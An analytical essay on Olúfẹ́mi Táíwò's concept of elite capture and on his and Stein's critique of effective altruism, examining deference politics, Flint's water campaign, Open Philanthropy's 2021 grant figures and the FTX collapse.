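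If the others in the meeting defer to the professor, he gains influence, but the same people remain outside. They benefit only if he happens to know what they need and wants it too. Táíwò calls the hope that they will benefit anyway "racial Reaganomics", after the theory that wealth at the top trickles down. They may even lose out if people focus on their supposed spokesman instead of the conditions that keep them away.

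The argument shows that deference can leave absent people no better off. That is enough for Táíwò to reject it as a general rule, but it does not show that deference usually fails. He concedes that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present, and that deference often improves on what people did before. How well it works depends a lot on the subject. The professor and the cleaner may have similar experiences of the police but quite different experiences of landlords, and Táíwò does not try to measure how far their interests diverge.

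He also thinks deference harms the people who take part in it. It lets those who defer avoid responsibility for their own judgements, and it requires those who receive deference to turn their suffering into a credential, as though people reliably learned from pain. Táíwò, who mentions having survived abuse and violence, thinks that suffering damages people more often than it enlightens them. He ended the call by suggesting that he and Helen write something together.

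### The Washington street painting

In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, Mayor Muriel Bowser of Washington, D.C., had "Black Lives Matter" painted in 35-foot letters on a street leading to the White House. Four days earlier, police had violently cleared protesters from nearby Lafayette Square, shortly before President Trump walked through it to be photographed at a church. Táíwò calls gestures like Bowser's "symbolic identity politics". *Power to the People*, a critical review of the book in The Raven, discusses such gestures.

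The protesters wanted the police to stop killing Black people, and many of them wanted cities to spend less on policing. Bowser had influence over both the street and the police budget, and she chose to have the street painted. The painting cost very little and brought her national attention while she was quarrelling with Trump over the federal forces in her city, but it changed nothing about the police. She had proposed increasing their budget that spring, and the local Black Lives Matter chapter called the painting a distraction from real policy changes.

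This is elite capture in Táíwò's sense even if Bowser was sincere. A large movement had made the slogan powerful, and an official who controlled a street used it for something narrower than the movement wanted. Deference would have made matters worse, because Bowser is Black, and anyone who treated her as the voice of the city's Black residents would have had trouble explaining why some of them were angry with her.

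The city council voted to ban police neck restraints a few days later, which was closer to what the protesters were asking for. The painting may have helped to keep up the pressure, and Táíwò does not dismiss symbols altogether. He told The Drift that "woke capitalism", the use of social justice language by big companies, was a real victory for the left, because even the richest people now had to at least profess support for a moral consensus against open racial domination. That victory has looked less secure since March 2025, when Washington began removing the painting after a Republican congressman introduced a bill to withhold transport money from the city unless it did so.

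### Constructive politics

Táíwò's alternative is constructive politics, which means building new institutions and pursuing outcomes that change who holds power, rather than arguing about who should speak in existing institutions. His view of reparations also emphasizes building.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is his clearest example. In April 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River, and by May residents were complaining about its colour and alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead levels within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. The emergency manager who had overseen the switch was Black, like many of the residents, but his being in charge had not protected them.

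The residents already knew that something was wrong, but they needed proof too strong for officials to ignore. They built the new "room" by working with scientists who had laboratories and handing out kits so that their neighbours could send in samples. Their results discredited the official report and made Flint a national scandal. Residents kept campaigning for new pipes and compensation, and by the time Táíwò wrote his essay, the state had agreed to a $600 million settlement. He did not call this a complete victory, since lawyers would take part of the money and no payment could undo the poisoning.

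Flint also shows that knowledge from experience matters in constructive politics. The residents noticed the problem first, and the scientists helped because they took the complaints seriously. But nobody asked the residents to represent an identity, and they could judge the effort by whether it got the lead out of the water.

A more ambitious example in the book is the schools run by Cabral's independence party. Lilica Boal, who was born in Cabo Verde in 1934, joined the liberation movement as a student in Portugal and later directed the party's school in Guinea. She developed a curriculum that fitted her students' lives better than the colonial one and helped some of them to study abroad. In a largely sympathetic review in The Point, also titled *Elite Capture*, Nicholas Whittaker writes that the party's schools took in children displaced by the war, met their basic needs, arranged timetables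 around local life and aimed for equal numbers of girls and boys. Colonial schools had helped to decide who could enter positions of power, and the party's schools gave other children a chance to do so.

But the same party later ran a one-party state, which shows that people who build new institutions can become a new elite. A liberation movement that bans its rivals after winning a war removes some of the organisations that could restrain it. Táíwò recognises this danger and quotes the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon, who warned that the middle classes of newly independent countries would turn national liberation into "an empty shell". The remedies Táíwò suggested to The Nation were to narrow the gap between elites and others, through cash transfers, reparations or high taxes on top earners, and to strengthen organisations that can restrain elites, such as unions of workers, tenants and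 debtors.

### What he keeps of identity politics

Táíwò does not want to abandon identity politics. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminist socialists in Boston, popularised the term in a 1977 manifesto. Women like its members had found that the National Organization for Women neglected race and Black nationalist groups neglected gender. They claimed the right to set political priorities based on their own experience. One founder, Barbara Smith, has since said that they never meant to work only with people identical to themselves and strongly believed in coalitions.

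Táíwò keeps this version, in which a group's experience can reveal what a larger movement has missed and the group can then join that movement on better terms. He describes a set of discussion questions that Smith and three other activists wrote for feminist meetings. The set begins with when participants first noticed themselves treating people of colour differently, and ends with how shared oppression as lesbians could connect white women with women of colour.

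As a contrasting example, Táíwò cites an April 2020 article in which Andrew Yang, who had recently run for president, urged Asian Americans to "step up" and visibly help with pandemic relief to counter racist hostility. Táíwò objected that Yang was telling the targets of racism to prove that they were American. Yang asked little of the non-Asian majority, whose votes he would need if he ran again.

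### Objections

Some critics on the left doubt that elites had to capture identity politics at all. Jacobin's *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?* (2022), a review by John-Baptiste Oduor, asks in its subtitle whether identity politics belonged to elites "all along". The Washington Examiner's *Is wokeness just for the elite?* contrasts Táíwò with writers such as Adolph Reed and Walter Benn Michaels, who think identity politics is inherently opposed to working-class power.

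The Collective acknowledged in its manifesto that a handful of its members had gained useful skills through token places in education and employment, which gives these critics some support. But under Freeman's definition, education alone does not make someone an elite. An elite must have power over the larger group, and the Collective had little power over anyone. In any case, an idea can start among educated people and still serve others, as Marxism did.

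A related complaint is that Táíwò barely answers these critics. Damage's *"Uncaptured" Identity Politics is No Substitute for a Politics of Class* points out that he names only two contemporary critics of identity politics in the book, which also includes a long digression on video games. He had said a little more to The Drift, where he called the choice between identity and class a false one, since someone can organise against homophobia and also be a communist. This shows that the two commitments are compatible, but not which one an organiser with little time and money should put first. Táíwò admitted that the practical question was complicated and depended on context. His critics give a more definite answer, whether or not it is the right one.

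A reviewer in The Raven agrees with Táíwò's diagnosis but thinks he leaves too little room for individuals and their beliefs. In the book, Táíwò uses the story of the emperor's new clothes to argue that a merchant who praises the naked emperor's outfit may simply be responding to incentives, without believing that the emperor is dressed. The reviewer replies that the merchant must still believe that praising the emperor is safer than laughing at him. Boal, too, acted on convictions when she left her young daughter with a grandmother and went to join the liberation struggle.

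The reviewer is right that incentives work only through what people believe about them. Táíwò can accept this and keep his practical advice. The merchant already knows that the emperor is naked, so he only needs to know that he can say so without going to prison. Táíwò told The Nation that challenging bad ideas is worthwhile but should not come before changing people's circumstances. The Point also defends him on this, because his portraits of activists show individuals slowly changing the systems around them.

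Whittaker worries about how the book will be used. Professors and magazine editors have praised it, and Whittaker can imagine corporate antiracism trainers handing out extracts. Táíwò expects something similar. "You can't ideology-proof a concept," he told The Nation, and he wondered only how far and how quickly people would co-opt this one.

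## Why did he criticise effective altruism, and does the argument hold?

Táíwò and Stein thought that effective altruism had come to depend on very rich donors and then gave them respectable reasons to fund whatever interested them. Grant records largely support the first claim. The second is harder to establish, and the figures they used to illustrate it are partly wrong.

### The movement and its richest donor

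Effective altruism began in the late 2000s among a small group of philosophers and charity researchers, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord at Oxford. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) gives the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets in sub-Saharan Africa and other places where malaria is common, as the classic example of a charity the movement supports. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, or roughly one for every $5,200.

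Some effective altruists practise earning to give, which means choosing a high-paying career so they can donate much of the income. Many also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so longtermists think even a small cut in the risk of human extinction could do more good than a large and certain benefit now. They worry especially about engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

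Sam Bankman-Fried took up both ideas. While he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacAskill recommended that he earn to give. He became a trader, worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and then founded FTX, which made him a fortune of $16 billion. In 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund for longtermist projects, which had made 262 grants and investments by June. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after it came out that he had secretly used customers' money to cover his own trades. A year later, a New York court convicted him on seven counts of fraud and money laundering, according to the New Statesman (2023). Wenar (2024) gives his sentence as 25 years in prison.

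### The argument in The Guardian

Táíwò and Stein begin with who holds power in philanthropy. The rich give the money and everyone else receives it, so a donor who dislikes what an organisation is doing can stop funding it. The donor may never need to threaten this, because a director whose whole budget comes from one billionaire knows what that donor likes and can propose it before being asked.

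Effective altruism should have limited this power, because a donor who wanted to fund an opera house would have to explain why it did more good than mosquito nets. Táíwò and Stein accept that the movement's use of evidence improved charity, and they credit it with drawing attention to unconditional cash transfers for poor people and to global health, including pandemic preparedness. But they argue that the movement also developed a political culture that "practically invites" capture by the rich.

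In Táíwò and Stein's account, the movement's ideas gave donors new justifications. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the rival crypto exchange Binance, said he would give away 99 per cent of his $33 billion before he died. He kept the money in the meantime on the grounds that a larger fortune would let him give more later, which is the reasoning behind earning to give. Longtermism, they say, let technology billionaires present their pet projects as a rigorous concern for humanity. They set aside its intellectual merits and discuss it as a "powerful rhetorical device".

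They also criticise how MacAskill built the movement, by recruiting in MIT fraternities and acting as a go-between for two of the richest men in the world. These were sensible ways to find money and future leaders, but in the authors' view they guaranteed that the movement's agenda would stay close to the interests of the people it courted. Former effective altruists had proposed structural reforms, some of them similar to participatory funding, in which the people affected by a philanthropic organisation help decide how it spends its money. The movement seemed to have largely ignored these proposals.

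The article has the same central idea as *Elite Capture*, which Táíwò had published earlier that year. The book probably influenced the article, although the article does not mention it. The book is more careful about motives. In it, elite capture can happen even when everyone is sincere, whereas the article accuses donors of having "cynical aspirations" and using longtermism as a "guise". Such accusations are hard to prove, and the argument does not need them, because a donor who sincerely worries about AI has just as much power over a grant budget as one who is pretending.

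### Nets and AI research

The article relies mainly on comparing two sums that Open Philanthropy gave in 2021. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Táíwò and Stein, it gave $80 million to study potential risks from advanced AI, its second-largest amount for any issue, and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation. Malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020.

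The $80 million figure for AI is plausible. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the largest grant, $38.9 million over three years for a think tank at Georgetown. Nearly half of the money therefore went to the authors' own university, for research on security policy and new technology. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, another $11 million went to CHAI, an academic AI safety centre, over five years. Multi-year grants like these make funding in 2021 look higher than in a typical year. According to the same overview, AI safety has received about 12 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy has given.

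The malaria figure does not match Open Philanthropy's records, which list eight grants to the Against Malaria Foundation between 2012 and 2020, worth about $58 million in total, and a ninth in 2024, but none in 2021. Táíwò and Stein may have been thinking of a different charity, Malaria Consortium. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $27 million for it to distribute nets in two Nigerian states and $2 million for related research. The Against Malaria Foundation received other support that year, including $52.8 million from GiveWell in October, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2022).

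The comparison has a bigger problem than naming the wrong charity, because it treats one charity's funding as the whole health budget. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists another $21.9 million for Malaria Consortium in March 2021, to provide medicine that prevents malaria during the season when it spreads most. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger report another $5 million to help Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduce a malaria vaccine. These grants bring the malaria total to at least $56 million.

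Global health as a whole received much more than AI. Berger announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, three times the previous year's amount. The money paid for treating malnutrition in Chad and encouraging vaccination in Pakistan, among other things. GiveWell expected to carry roughly $100 million over to 2022, but the remaining $200 million or so was still two and a half times the AI figure. If AI ranked second among the foundation's causes, global health almost certainly ranked first.

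Táíwò and Stein could reply that the $80 million should have gone to health as well. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved in 2021, it would have saved about 15,000 lives, which is a serious objection to the AI grants. But GiveWell was already holding money back because it expected to find much better uses for it over the next few years than it could find immediately, so it might have held back another $80 million too. The money could have gone straight to poor households as cash, an approach the article praises, although GiveWell thought the best mosquito-net programmes did many times more good per dollar.

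The balance may have changed since. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) first suggested that AI and other longtermist causes were crowding out global health, but its author withdrew some of those conclusions after adding missing data. In the revised figures, GiveWell's funding held steady while the movement's total funding grew.

### Do the donors choose the causes?

Other figures are better evidence that the movement depends on a few people. In the discussion of *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records, GiveWell said it had raised $595 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy had therefore promised about half of it. The members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income, gave a total of $22.7 million in 2021.

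Berger wanted the larger commitment to give GiveWell more autonomy, and the foundation planned to defer more to GiveWell's judgement. But the foundation's plan to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 was tentative and might change if its assets did. This fits the article's point that even a considerate donor can withdraw.

Bankman-Fried's money changed the movement faster. His fund supplied $97 million of the $139.5 million that the tally recorded for longtermist causes in the part of 2022 it covers. That somewhat overstates his share, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants late. Still, one new donor had apparently become the largest funder of this work within months. When FTX failed, the fund closed and many of its most recent recipients had to return their grants. Táíwò and Stein would have made a stronger case with these figures than with the ones about mosquito nets.

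Effective altruism's dependence on donors does not show that donors chose its causes, because the ideas came before most of the money. Bankman-Fried learned about effective altruism from MacAskill before he was rich, and MIT Technology Review traces the movement's interest in distant threats to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to early AI research in Berkeley.

Donors can still decide which ideas do well. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who is a longtermist by some definitions, told the magazine that a few key funders "consciously or unconsciously" select the ideas that appeal to them, and that people have to speak the funders' language to advance. Suppose ten young researchers each study a different threat to humanity, and the main funder finds two of them exciting. Ten years later, the researchers who study those two threats run institutes and hire people who agree with them, while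 the other eight have found other jobs, even though nobody has changed their mind or taken an order. This is very close to what Táíwò means by elite capture, but Kemp's account is one insider's testimony and doesn't show how often it happens.

An agenda can be good even if donors have captured it. A shipping magnate may pay for lighthouses because he owns ships, but the lighthouses still prevent wrecks. Judging whether AI research deserves $80 million requires examining the arguments for it, and Táíwò and Stein chose to leave longtermism's merits aside. They nevertheless call it "practically and morally dubious" to compare public health spending with a possible future of billions of digital people. Their argument about donors is a reason to check the case for AI research more carefully, but it doesn't show whether that case is sound.

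Their suspicion is most justified where results are hardest to measure. GiveWell estimated that its grants for nets did 16 times as much good as cash transfers in Nigeria, 15 times as much in Uganda and 8 times as much in Togo. It had already lowered these estimates because other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. For Togo, it assumed they would have covered 60 cents of every dollar. A donor who prefers to give to Togo can see that, by GiveWell's estimates, a grant for nets there does half as much good as one in Nigeria. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a think tank that studies AI policy, so the tastes of donors and their advisers count for more. The movement's metrics therefore restrain donors, but much less in longtermist work than in global health.

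### What the fraud proves

People usually reply to articles like this one that a fraud by one supporter does not discredit a method. A mosquito net, for example, works no matter who paid for it. MacAskill responded to the collapse by tweeting that effective altruism stresses integrity, honesty and respect for "common-sense moral constraints". The New Statesman objected that this would be an adequate answer only if the whole affair were a thought experiment.

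Táíwò and Stein were criticising a culture more than a method, so the reply only partly meets their point. Bankman-Fried's association with the movement improved his reputation, which probably helped him attract investors, and prominent effective altruists worked for his foundation. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes a warning that any scandal involving Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage the movement, and also quotes The Economist on the movement's failure to scrutinise its biggest funder.

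This was a serious failure of oversight, but a different problem from capture. A hospital can take money from a swindler without letting him choose the treatments, and an honest donor can distort a charity's priorities for decades. The collapse of FTX is good evidence that relying on one donor is dangerous, but weak evidence that longtermism serves the interests of the rich.

### The "robot apocalypse"

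Táíwò and Stein also wrote that a fraudulent crypto company was "far more likely than a robot apocalypse". That may be true, but it doesn't help much in deciding where to spend money. People insure their houses against fire even though they are far more likely to lose an umbrella. Táíwò and Stein also assume that AI risk is improbable or distant, which many people who worry about it deny. In a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal thought it plausible that AI would do the vast majority of productive labour more cheaply than people "later this century", which children alive today might live to see.

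The article came out in the same month as ChatGPT. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, and the companies that build it now treat keeping control of their models as a practical problem. This makes the phrase "robot apocalypse" look dismissive and the early research grants look more sensible than they did in 2022, though it does not prove that a catastrophe is likely. It also doesn't weaken the argument about donors; if anything, who pays for this work matters more now that more depends on it. Wenar points out that effective altruists filled the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until a crisis in November 2023.

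### Two ways to care about future people

The article calls it a "peculiar conclusion" that we should not discriminate against people because of when they are born. This is surprising from Táíwò, who criticises Rawls in his own book for neglecting people's grandchildren and ends it by asking readers to think of themselves as ancestors. He does not compare the two views in the article, but both start from the idea that a life does not matter less because it comes later.

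Longtermists often count how many people might live in the future and prioritise threats that could prevent all those lives. Severe climate change would kill a great many people but probably not everyone, so, as MIT Technology Review notes, it is not one of their core causes. It is central for Táíwò, who asks what each generation inherits and from whom. The number of people who might live in the far future does not change that question.

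A longtermist could answer that extinction would leave no one to inherit anything, including a just world, so Táíwò has his own reasons to help prevent it. This seems right, and it justifies some spending on AI safety and pandemics even if such work shouldn't usually come before the needs of people alive now.

### Would participatory funding help?

In 2022 a political action committee that Bankman-Fried funded spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon. Many residents had never heard of Flynn and were suspicious of the money, and he lost the primary. The recipients of philanthropy have no such vote, but participatory funding would give them something like a vote.

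It would be easiest to introduce in global health, where families in Togo, for example, could help decide whether the next grant should buy nets or pay nurses. Farhad Ebrahimi, whose Chorus Foundation funds communities affected by climate change so that they can build their own power, told MIT Technology Review that effective altruism's approach seemed "very 'benevolent dictator'". But a village committee would also be open to elite capture. Cash transfers avoid some of that risk by letting each household decide for itself.

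Longtermist work is harder to open to the people it affects, because many of them do not exist yet. AI risk affects everyone alive, so it is better suited to elected governments than to any grant committee. Asking billionaires to give their money to a professional foundation and stay out of its decisions would be simpler, but it would only move control from one person to a small board. Having more independent donors would probably do more to prevent another FTX, though most of them would still be much richer than the people they were trying to help.

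The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of the movement in June 2022, and the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical perspectives on AI. These contests do not meet the demand for shared control, because a donor can pay for criticism and keep all of his power.

### A more radical criticism

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, had gone further in her 2021 essay "Against 'Effective Altruism'". She objects to the movement's attempt to rank good deeds from a detached, supposedly neutral standpoint. She thinks that seeing what a situation calls for requires particular sensitivities and an understanding of its history. She argues that the method therefore favours small improvements that are easy to measure and overlooks political movements that might change the institutions behind the suffering.

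Táíwò and Stein are more accepting of measurement than Crary is. They complain that effective altruists neglected "proven, efficient solutions to imminent needs" in favour of research that excited their donors, and so failed to meet the movement's own standards. GiveWell's records are a partial answer to that complaint, but not to Crary's doubt that such numbers capture what matters most. An evaluator would probably reply to her that anyone with a limited budget has to compare spending on nets with spending on nurses somehow, and that refusing to use numbers only hides the comparison.

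The demand for proven solutions is also a problem for Táíwò's own proposals. MacAskill said in 2018 that before he recommended trying to shift power, he would need an argument that a particular way of opposing inequality was the best thing to do. Nobody has run a trial of cancelling the debts of climate-vulnerable countries or of setting up a public authority for carbon removal. Táíwò could reply, as Crary might, that large political changes are worth attempting even though nobody can calculate their results in advance. But people who fund AI research say much the same about their own work, so he would need a reason for objecting to it other than that it is unproven.
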